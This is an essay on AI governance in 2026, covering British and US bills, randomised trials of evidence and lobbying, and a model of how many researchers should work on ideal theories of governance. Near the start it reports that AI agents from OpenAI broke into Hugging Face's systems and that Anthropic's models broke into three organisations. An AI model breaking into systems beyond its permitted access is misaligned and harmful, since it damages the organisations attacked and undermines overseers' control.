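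On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment on AI to its own cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause from the same week that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. These powers would be substantial, though much of the detail will depend on later regulations.

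It is unclear how much ControlAI contributed to the government's change of position, because recent break-ins by AI systems might have led the government to act even if nobody had briefed MPs. ControlAI's supporters had spent months proposing powers over AI in the same bill, and Sobel's amendment had also called for a report on the causes of AI emergencies. But in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the Hugging Face attack was one reason the peer Lionel Tarassenko proposed legal powers for the government's AI Security Institute.

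The government's proposal provides for inspections and learning from incidents, but leaves out the ban and the kill switch. It looks more like a response to July's attacks than a concession to ControlAI, although the briefings may have made MPs more willing to accept it.

### Experiments on mayors and legislators

Campaigners can't observe what would have happened without them, but experimenters can estimate this by choosing at random whom to approach. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, did this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors due to attend a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk presenting trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came.

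Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminder letters. In the control group, 32 per cent were. Attending the 45-minute talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points. About 334 mayors attended, so the talk led roughly 33 more municipalities to send the letters.

The policy was unusually easy to adopt, though, because letters are cheap and an organisation that the mayors trusted had arranged the talk. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, they found that most changed their beliefs about a programme for young children after seeing a study's results, but about a quarter didn't.

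*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in the US Congress that randomly assigned some offices to a programme connecting them with researchers on child and family policy. Afterwards, those offices reported valuing research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used more research than the control group's. The researchers in the programme also learned more about policy, which fits Dafoe's view that much of the value of this work comes from what people learn by doing it.

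Later work suggests that governments often fail to act for reasons other than a lack of evidence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run on their messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested improvement only 27 per cent of the time, and the strength of the evidence made little difference to whether they did. They were much more likely to improve a message they already sent than to start sending a new one. Something similar may have happened in Britain, where the government proposed adding AI to a bill already before Parliament but refused to support a separate one.

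Trials of lobbying have produced mixed results. Bergan and Cole (2015) found that calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for an anti-bullying bill. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect. An extra lobbyist may therefore not change votes on AI, especially when companies are lobbying against her.

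These experiments also didn't test attempts to change policymakers' aims, such as persuading mayors that their town should raise less money or spend it on something else. The mayors already wanted people to pay their taxes, and they learned about a way to achieve it. The trials support Premise 3 where policymakers know what they want but lack information about how to get it. They can't show whether a lobbyist or a philosopher would do more for a legislator who hasn't decided what she wants from AI.

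### What Americans proposed in 2026

American lawmakers had plenty of proposals by the end of 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to the fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

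According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to twenty years. In November both the House and Senate versions were still in committee.

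Anthropic lobbied for a much narrower bill. Under its draft, independent evaluators would examine AI companies and report serious dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a federal judge could then stop a release, but only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Under the draft, no other federal or state body could order a company to stop a release, so it would also settle who holds power over AI, a question Dafoe put under ideal governance.

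In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had separately proposed that developers slow down in a controlled way. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Agreement among three rivals is unusual, but they could still disagree about how much to slow down and who should check that they do.

Nearly all of these proposals describe harms to avoid. An exception is a small part of SB 53 that sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for developing AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. This positive, if modest, objective became law alongside rules about catastrophes. The cluster depends on the state finding the money, whereas companies pay most of the cost of the safety rules.

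The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republicans in the House.

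Wiblin thinks some measures could still pass, including better protection against the theft of AI models, stricter export controls, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. He guesses that the most popular might get 70, 80 or even 90 votes in the Senate. Legislators could support any of these measures without agreeing on what a good future with AI would look like. Compulsory incident reporting is also the policy that needed no ideal in the earlier comparison.

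### What held the proposals back

Lack of access explains only part of these results. The Center for AI Policy and ControlAI both got hundreds of meetings, often with people who knew little about the subject. ControlAI considers lack of awareness the main bottleneck and expects each supporter to make the next easier to win. That may be true of backbenchers and congressional staff, but ministers have heard a lot about AI, mostly from companies. The companies also spend heavily on elections. CNBC reports that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, won their primaries. Most of the candidates backed by a rival group also won, so both groups may be choosing likely winners.

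The campaigners also had plenty of proposals. Sobel had a complete bill, Sanders and Casar had another, and Anthropic had a draft. Green-Lowe complains that many more policy ideas have gone years without anyone to promote them. Better drafting might have won over a few doubters, but it is hard to believe that clearer definitions would have persuaded the British government or President Trump to support a ban.

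A lack of political will was the most obvious obstacle. Sobel's bill lacked the government's support, and the American bills face a president who opposes binding regulation. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development, so public opinion isn't the problem. More advocates might help turn that opinion into votes, which is the best argument for Premise 3 from the events of 2026.

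But "political will" can hide a disagreement about aims. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before release and favours innovation with few regulatory barriers. The president's positive objective is American leadership in AI, and he gives it more weight than the sponsors of a ban do. He may also think the danger is smaller than they do. A description of a better future might change how he weighs leadership against safety, but it wouldn't change his estimate of the danger. A lobbyist with evidence about July's attacks might do more.

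Positive visions claim to supply agreement on aims, which is one of the four possible gaps, and the proposals most likely to pass are those that need the least agreement of this kind. The British bill, for example, defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security, so MPs can support the ban without deciding which public decisions people should always make for themselves.

Sanders and Casar's bill would only postpone such questions. Once the new department had staff and safety rules, the pause would end and officials would have to decide which systems to allow. They could use the rules to judge whether a system able to do most office work was safe, but not whether the country should want it. Officials could leave that second question to the market, or Congress could give the department a wider purpose than safety. Someone would have to work out that purpose before the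 pause ended, though the work would be of little use to the department if the bill never left committee.

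## How many people should work on ideal theories

Gillis defended ideal governance in a forum post, *What if AI development goes well* (2022). One reader found ideal theories useful and guessed that more than zero people should write them, but asked why many should. Justifying many more would require showing that an extra person does more good working on ideal theories than elsewhere in AI governance. Gillis agreed that this was the next thing to discuss. He had no general view on numbers, thought the answer might depend on the problem, and had mainly wanted people interested in policy to stop treating the approach as irrelevant.

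How many people should work on ideal theories depends on the marginal value of adding one more. If ten people already do, we have to compare what an eleventh would add with what the same person would add by briefing legislators.

### Why a few might be enough

A field that doubles its practical staff doesn't have to double its theorists, because any number of people can use the same written theory. A model charter for AI companies, for example, takes as much work to write for one company as for fifty. Lobbying doesn't scale this way, since a lobbyist can brief only one minister at a time.

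This assumes that the charter is good. The drafters of a windfall clause, for example, might not notice that its threshold was too high for any firm to reach. If each outside reader independently has an even chance of noticing such a flaw, the chance that four readers all miss it is about 6 per cent.

Ideal theories also go out of date as the technology changes. Suppose researchers want current theories on ten subjects, and each theory takes one person two years to write and lasts four years. Five people would have to work full time just to keep them up to date.

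People also disagree about what a good future contains, so a field with only one ideal would be of little use to anyone who rejected that ideal. This is a reason to want several rival theories, but hardly dozens.

### An illustration with 100 people

A simple model can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

In a field of 100 people, *x* write ideal theories and the other 100 − *x* do practical work. If nobody supplies good aims, the practical people waste a share *k* of their effort by working towards the wrong things. Each theorist removes about 18 per cent of the waste that remains, so *x* theorists reduce it to *k*·e^(−*x*/5). The total value of the field's work is

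*V* = (100 − *x*)(1 − *k*·e^(−*x*/5)).

| Theorists | Value if *k* = 0.5 | Value if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 58.5 | 90.9 |
| 4 | 74.4 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| 20 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If half of all practical effort would go to waste, the best number of theorists is about 11, and they raise the total from 50 to 84. The first theorist adds 8.5 points, the eleventh adds less than 0.2, and a twelfth would slightly lower the total. With fifty theorists, the total is no higher than with none. If only a tenth of the effort would go to waste, the best number is about 3.5, and the total rises from 90 to about 92.

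So the sceptic can be right that only a few people should write ideal theories, even if those few are the most valuable people in the field. Likewise, the earlier theories may have been useful even if another one would be of little use.

Nobody knows what *k* is for AI governance, but in this model it is worse to have too few theorists than too many. Having four theorists when *k* is 0.5 loses about 10 points, while having eleven when *k* is 0.1 loses about 4. If the two values are equally likely, the best number is about nine. Doubting that aims matter much is therefore not enough reason to choose the lowest number.

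The best number of theorists grows more slowly than the field, because everyone can read the same theories. With 1,000 people and *k* = 0.5, the best number is about 23, and a field ten times as large needs only twice as many.

### Rival approaches to one problem

Philosophers of science have studied the similar question of how to divide researchers among methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing with models, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only the models would have worked.

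In one version of Kitcher's mathematics, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*rn*)). Here *p* is its chance of success with unlimited workers, and *r* measures how quickly extra workers help. The illustration above uses the same curve for the waste that theorists remove. If there are *N* workers and at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the better method is

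*n* = (*rN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*r*.

For example, suppose *N* is 100, *r* is 0.05, and the two values of *p* are 0.6 and 0.3. The community should put about 57 people on the better method and 43 on the worse one, for an 83 per cent chance of success. If everybody used the better method, the chance would be 60 per cent. In a community of ten, though, everybody should use the better method, because even the tenth person adds more there than they would on the worse one.

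Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had arguments that seemed rigorous that no force could move the continents, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks ideal theory is the weaker approach to AI governance could still be glad that somebody is trying it.

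Kitcher's chemists need only one method to succeed, but a good law needs both a sensible aim and enough votes, so his formula is a better guide to dividing theorists among rival ideals than to dividing people between theory and lobbying. It suggests that a very small group of theorists should concentrate on the most promising ideal and leave the alternatives until more theorists join.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose ten theorists could remove all the waste in the illustration, and progress followed his curve for such methods. With *k* = 0.5, the first theorist would add less than one point and the fifth would add more than six. All ten would raise the total from 50 to 90. A funder who paid for one theorist as an experiment would probably conclude that the work was useless. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director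 can move a whole group to a new method at once. For ideal governance, that would mean an institute instead of scattered posts. But six people were enough to turn Bostrom's suggestion of a windfall clause into a detailed proposal, so the critical mass for a single subject may be small.

He also finds that selfish scientists can divide themselves between methods better than high-minded ones. If everyone who used the successful method shares a prize, some scientists will leave the crowded method to improve their own chances. With the numbers above, 72 would end up on the better method and 28 on the other, giving an 81 per cent chance of success. AI governance has no such prize. In 2025 MacAskill observed that some technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while public campaigners earned much less and attracted more hatred. Such pay reflects what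 companies want, so it won't draw people into a subject just because it is neglected.

### A simulation and its critics

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists moving around a map. Each square stood for one way of researching a topic, and some gave more important results than others. "Followers" preferred squares that other scientists had already found rewarding, while "mavericks" looked for squares that nobody had visited.

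In 500 rounds, 400 followers explored 17 per cent of the important squares. With ten mavericks added, the community explored 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had stimulated the followers as well as making discoveries of their own. But ten mavericks working alone explored 12 per cent in the same time, so their own exploration could account for the whole gain of 11 percentage points.

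The simulation also doesn't show by itself that mavericks should be rare. A community of 400 mavericks explored 90 per cent of the important squares in only 200 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a small number because they assume mavericks cost more, since they can't borrow as much equipment and background research from their neighbours. They say the exact balance is hard to determine without a more detailed model.

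Other philosophers have challenged the result. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identify errors in the argument and deny that seeking novelty has to be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the suggestion that everyone should explore results from implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, mixing explorers with people who follow them helps under some conditions.

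Ideal theorists and policy researchers can each be mavericks or followers. A theorist might write about basic income after dozens of others have, while a lobbyist might try something new. The simulation gives some support to looking in neglected places, but it doesn't show how many theorists a field should have.

### What theorists contribute besides their writing

For AI governance, Dafoe prefers a "field-building model" of research, in which most of the value comes from building up a field of competent and trusted people. This model underlies his 80 per cent estimate. He contrasts it with the "product model", in which research is valuable for its written answers to particular questions, as vaccine research is valuable for producing a vaccine.

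If he is right, the argument that a few theorists are enough applies to only a fifth of what they contribute. Fifty governments can read the same draft constitution for an AI agency, but its author can attend only one negotiation at a time. The tenth person to study the subject might write nothing new but still be the only expert available when a tenth government asks for help.

But researchers who study export controls or safety audits also gain competence and contacts. Suppose a theorist and an applied researcher each contribute 80 points by becoming useful experts, and each writes something worth between 0 and 20. Choosing the wrong one then loses at most 20 points. Dafoe's estimate supports funding governance research in general more than it supports funding ideal theory. It also doesn't show that people who could work in advocacy should do research instead, because lobbyists learn on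 the job too.

The balance may also change over time. Dafoe thinks the product model becomes more accurate as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent. His extreme example is drafting the constitution of an important new institution, and even there he expects the experts' unwritten knowledge to matter. A few good drafters could probably write the statement of purpose that Sanders and Casar's proposed department would need.

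How much the field loses when someone becomes a theorist also depends on what she would do otherwise. It loses little if a political philosopher who is bored by meetings and bad at small talk chooses theory over lobbying, but a great deal if a former congressional aide who knows forty legislators gives up lobbying to write about the year 2100. If the field hires the philosopher from a university, it loses no lobbyist and pays only her salary. Robeyns might welcome the move, since she wants philosophers to spend less time refining theories of perfect justice and more time working with policy scholars.

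Theorists risk losing touch with practice. A group that talks mainly to itself could spend years designing an agency whose powers no government would grant. Dafoe says the field should resemble a "Metropolis" with many connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated "Island". Theorists could spend part of each year advising officials, which would also reduce the practical work lost to theory. If theorists in the illustration kept half of their practical value, the best number of theorists would rise from 11 to about 15 with *k* = 0.5, and from 3.5 to about 7 with *k* = 0.1.

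According to a comment on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, Forethought instead recruited Stefan Torges to help turn research papers into action by approaching AI companies and developing policy ideas. This lets its researchers concentrate on research, but they will learn less about what companies accept than if they approached the companies themselves.

### The cost of sounding strange

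In his post, Gillis grants that weird theories of ideal governance may well be ineffective. One reader thought he had underestimated the problem, because any detailed account of a world with advanced AI will sound weird. The reader suggested that a medieval European would have been baffled by a modern democracy in which women and peasants read, vote and do intellectual jobs. Even on conservative assumptions, AI could end most employment, lengthen lives, make it possible to watch everybody and greatly increase wealth. A plan for governing such a society would sound at least as odd to us as modern democracy would have sounded to the medieval European.

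The reader worried about the effect on others in the field. AI safety was already struggling for respectability in 2022, and potential collaborators might first hear of it through a hostile article about digital people or space colonies. Gillis replied that theories about the near future, such as how work will change, need not sound so strange. The reader answered that even a theory about work would have to say whether digital workers should be legal persons. Gillis then conceded that he hadn't taken the problem seriously enough, though he suspected they still disagreed slightly about how far it extended. They agreed that designing institutions was valuable.

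Harm of this kind could lower the best number of theorists considerably, because it makes practical work less valuable too. Suppose each theorist makes officials slightly more dismissive and so reduces the field's total value by 1 per cent. With *k* = 0.5, the best number of theorists falls from 11 to about 8. With *k* = 0.1, even the first theorist produces no net gain.

The loss per theorist depends on what they publish and where. Draft clauses on who may halt a training run are unlikely to embarrass a lobbyist, but an essay on the voting rights of copied minds might. Its writer could share it with researchers first. What counts as strange also changes. By 2026 dozens of British parliamentarians supported a ban on superintelligence, which few of them would have raised as a subject in 2022. The reader's objection has weakened somewhat since 2022, but less for work on digital voters than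 for work on AI regulators.

### Whether the work can wait

Researchers could also develop ideal theories later. If humanity made itself safe first, as in the proposal for a "long reflection", it could debate its ideals without the pressure of an emergency. Many questions can wait. For example, a country that sets the wrong working hours can change its labour laws ten years later.

People who want the institutions that make the world safe to answer to the public can't put off designing them until the danger has passed, because those institutions help end the danger. For example, if governments create an agency with the power to shut down any AI project, they must decide at the outset who appoints its directors and who can remove them. They may have to decide within weeks, just after a disaster, and the first directors may resist any later change.

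Others would leave the research to AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. Such a system might do in a week what a theorist does in a year. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence, which does what people want, would arrive too late to help with some problems. Its examples include agreements to share power after AGI. This fits Dafoe's point that people promise to share more before they know who will be rich.

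Whether to design the agency now or wait for AI to help depends on when governments will need the design. In an invented example, the design is worth 5 if it is ready in time, and producing it takes effort worth 1 now or 0.1 later with AI. If *q* is the chance that governments will create the agency before AI can help, working now yields 5 − 1 = 4 and waiting yields 5(1 − *q*) − 0.1. Working now is better if *q* is more than 18 per cent.

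This assumes that a design written now will still be suitable. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, working now yields 1.5, and *q* has to exceed 68 per cent. So the case for starting early is stronger the less the work depends on details of the technology. It is stronger, for example, for writing rules against conflicts of interest than for setting the size of training run that requires a licence.

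*Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, describes a related dilemma for governments, which may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait too long. It recommends that governments start building the capacity to govern now. The danger of acting early applies mainly to passing laws, since a draft charter binds nobody until it is adopted. Theorists can therefore start work before legislators do, provided that nobody treats the first draft as final.

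Training also takes time. MacAskill estimates that a twenty-year-old student usually needs about three years to start contributing meaningfully to AI safety, and theorists may well need as long. A government that suddenly wanted advice could buy more computing power immediately, but it couldn't get more people who had studied the problem for years and whom it had reason to trust. That trust matters because the most capable AI systems may belong to the companies that the new agency would regulate.

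### How many people do it now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* comes closest to a headcount. It lists 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy, governance and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff, compared with about 100 people in 2022. The list has no category for ideal governance. Forethought, probably the organisation closest to the subject, is listed with eight people, or 1.6 per cent of the total.

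These figures are rough because the compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, took staff numbers from their websites and often guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. Another commenter expected undercounting to be the larger error, because many people work on AI safety at organisations that don't use the label. Ideal theorists in philosophy departments would be especially easy to miss.

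Forethought has grown since then. Its job advertisement for August 2026, *Operations Associate / Manager*, lists 15 staff. That figure includes people who don't do research, and much of the research is about dangers rather than ideals. Forethought's leader warned in November 2025, in *Forethought has room for more funding*, that it might soon find more good candidates than it could pay. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* asked for $2.4 million to maintain its existing budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. A donor considering the extra $1.5 million is in effect deciding whether more people should work on ideal theories, since the same money could pay for advocates.

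MacAskill made the most direct claim about where additional people would do the most good in a 2025 post addressed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He wanted about 15 per cent of the movement's members, and later 30 per cent or more, to work mainly on causes outside its established ones. His examples included the risk of coups using AI, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. He thought people who moved into such areas would generally do more good than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance.

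His reason was partly that hardly any fellowships or organisations train people for these subjects. That shortage shows that the areas are neglected, but not that an extra person could achieve much in them. In *How to Make the Future Better*, a later part of his Forethought series on better futures, he accepts that the case for this work depends on the concrete actions people can take, and he describes the actions he lists as only potential ones. He also concedes that his main arguments will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely.

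His experience does offer some evidence that small groups can matter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls attending seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and says that seeing how much early work on AI risk achieved is one reason he now works on what comes after. People remember the seminars that led somewhere, so this is a favourable example. It also fits the sceptic's view that a few people can be enough.

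Most of the work MacAskill describes is research on particular dangers, so his percentages are not a target for ideal theory. Someone can study how to prevent a coup, for example, without any picture of a good society. MacAskill also expects that, for a while, most people will have to build careers elsewhere and move into this work when there are organisations to employ them.

He and the sceptic may disagree less about numbers than they seem to. In the illustrative model, the recommended number of theorists for a field of 500 people is about 11 if *k* is 0.1 and 19 if it is 0.5. These figures are only as reliable as the model's invented inputs. But if the right number were anywhere near them, "only a few" could mean more people than work on ideal governance today, and hiring ten more might be enough.
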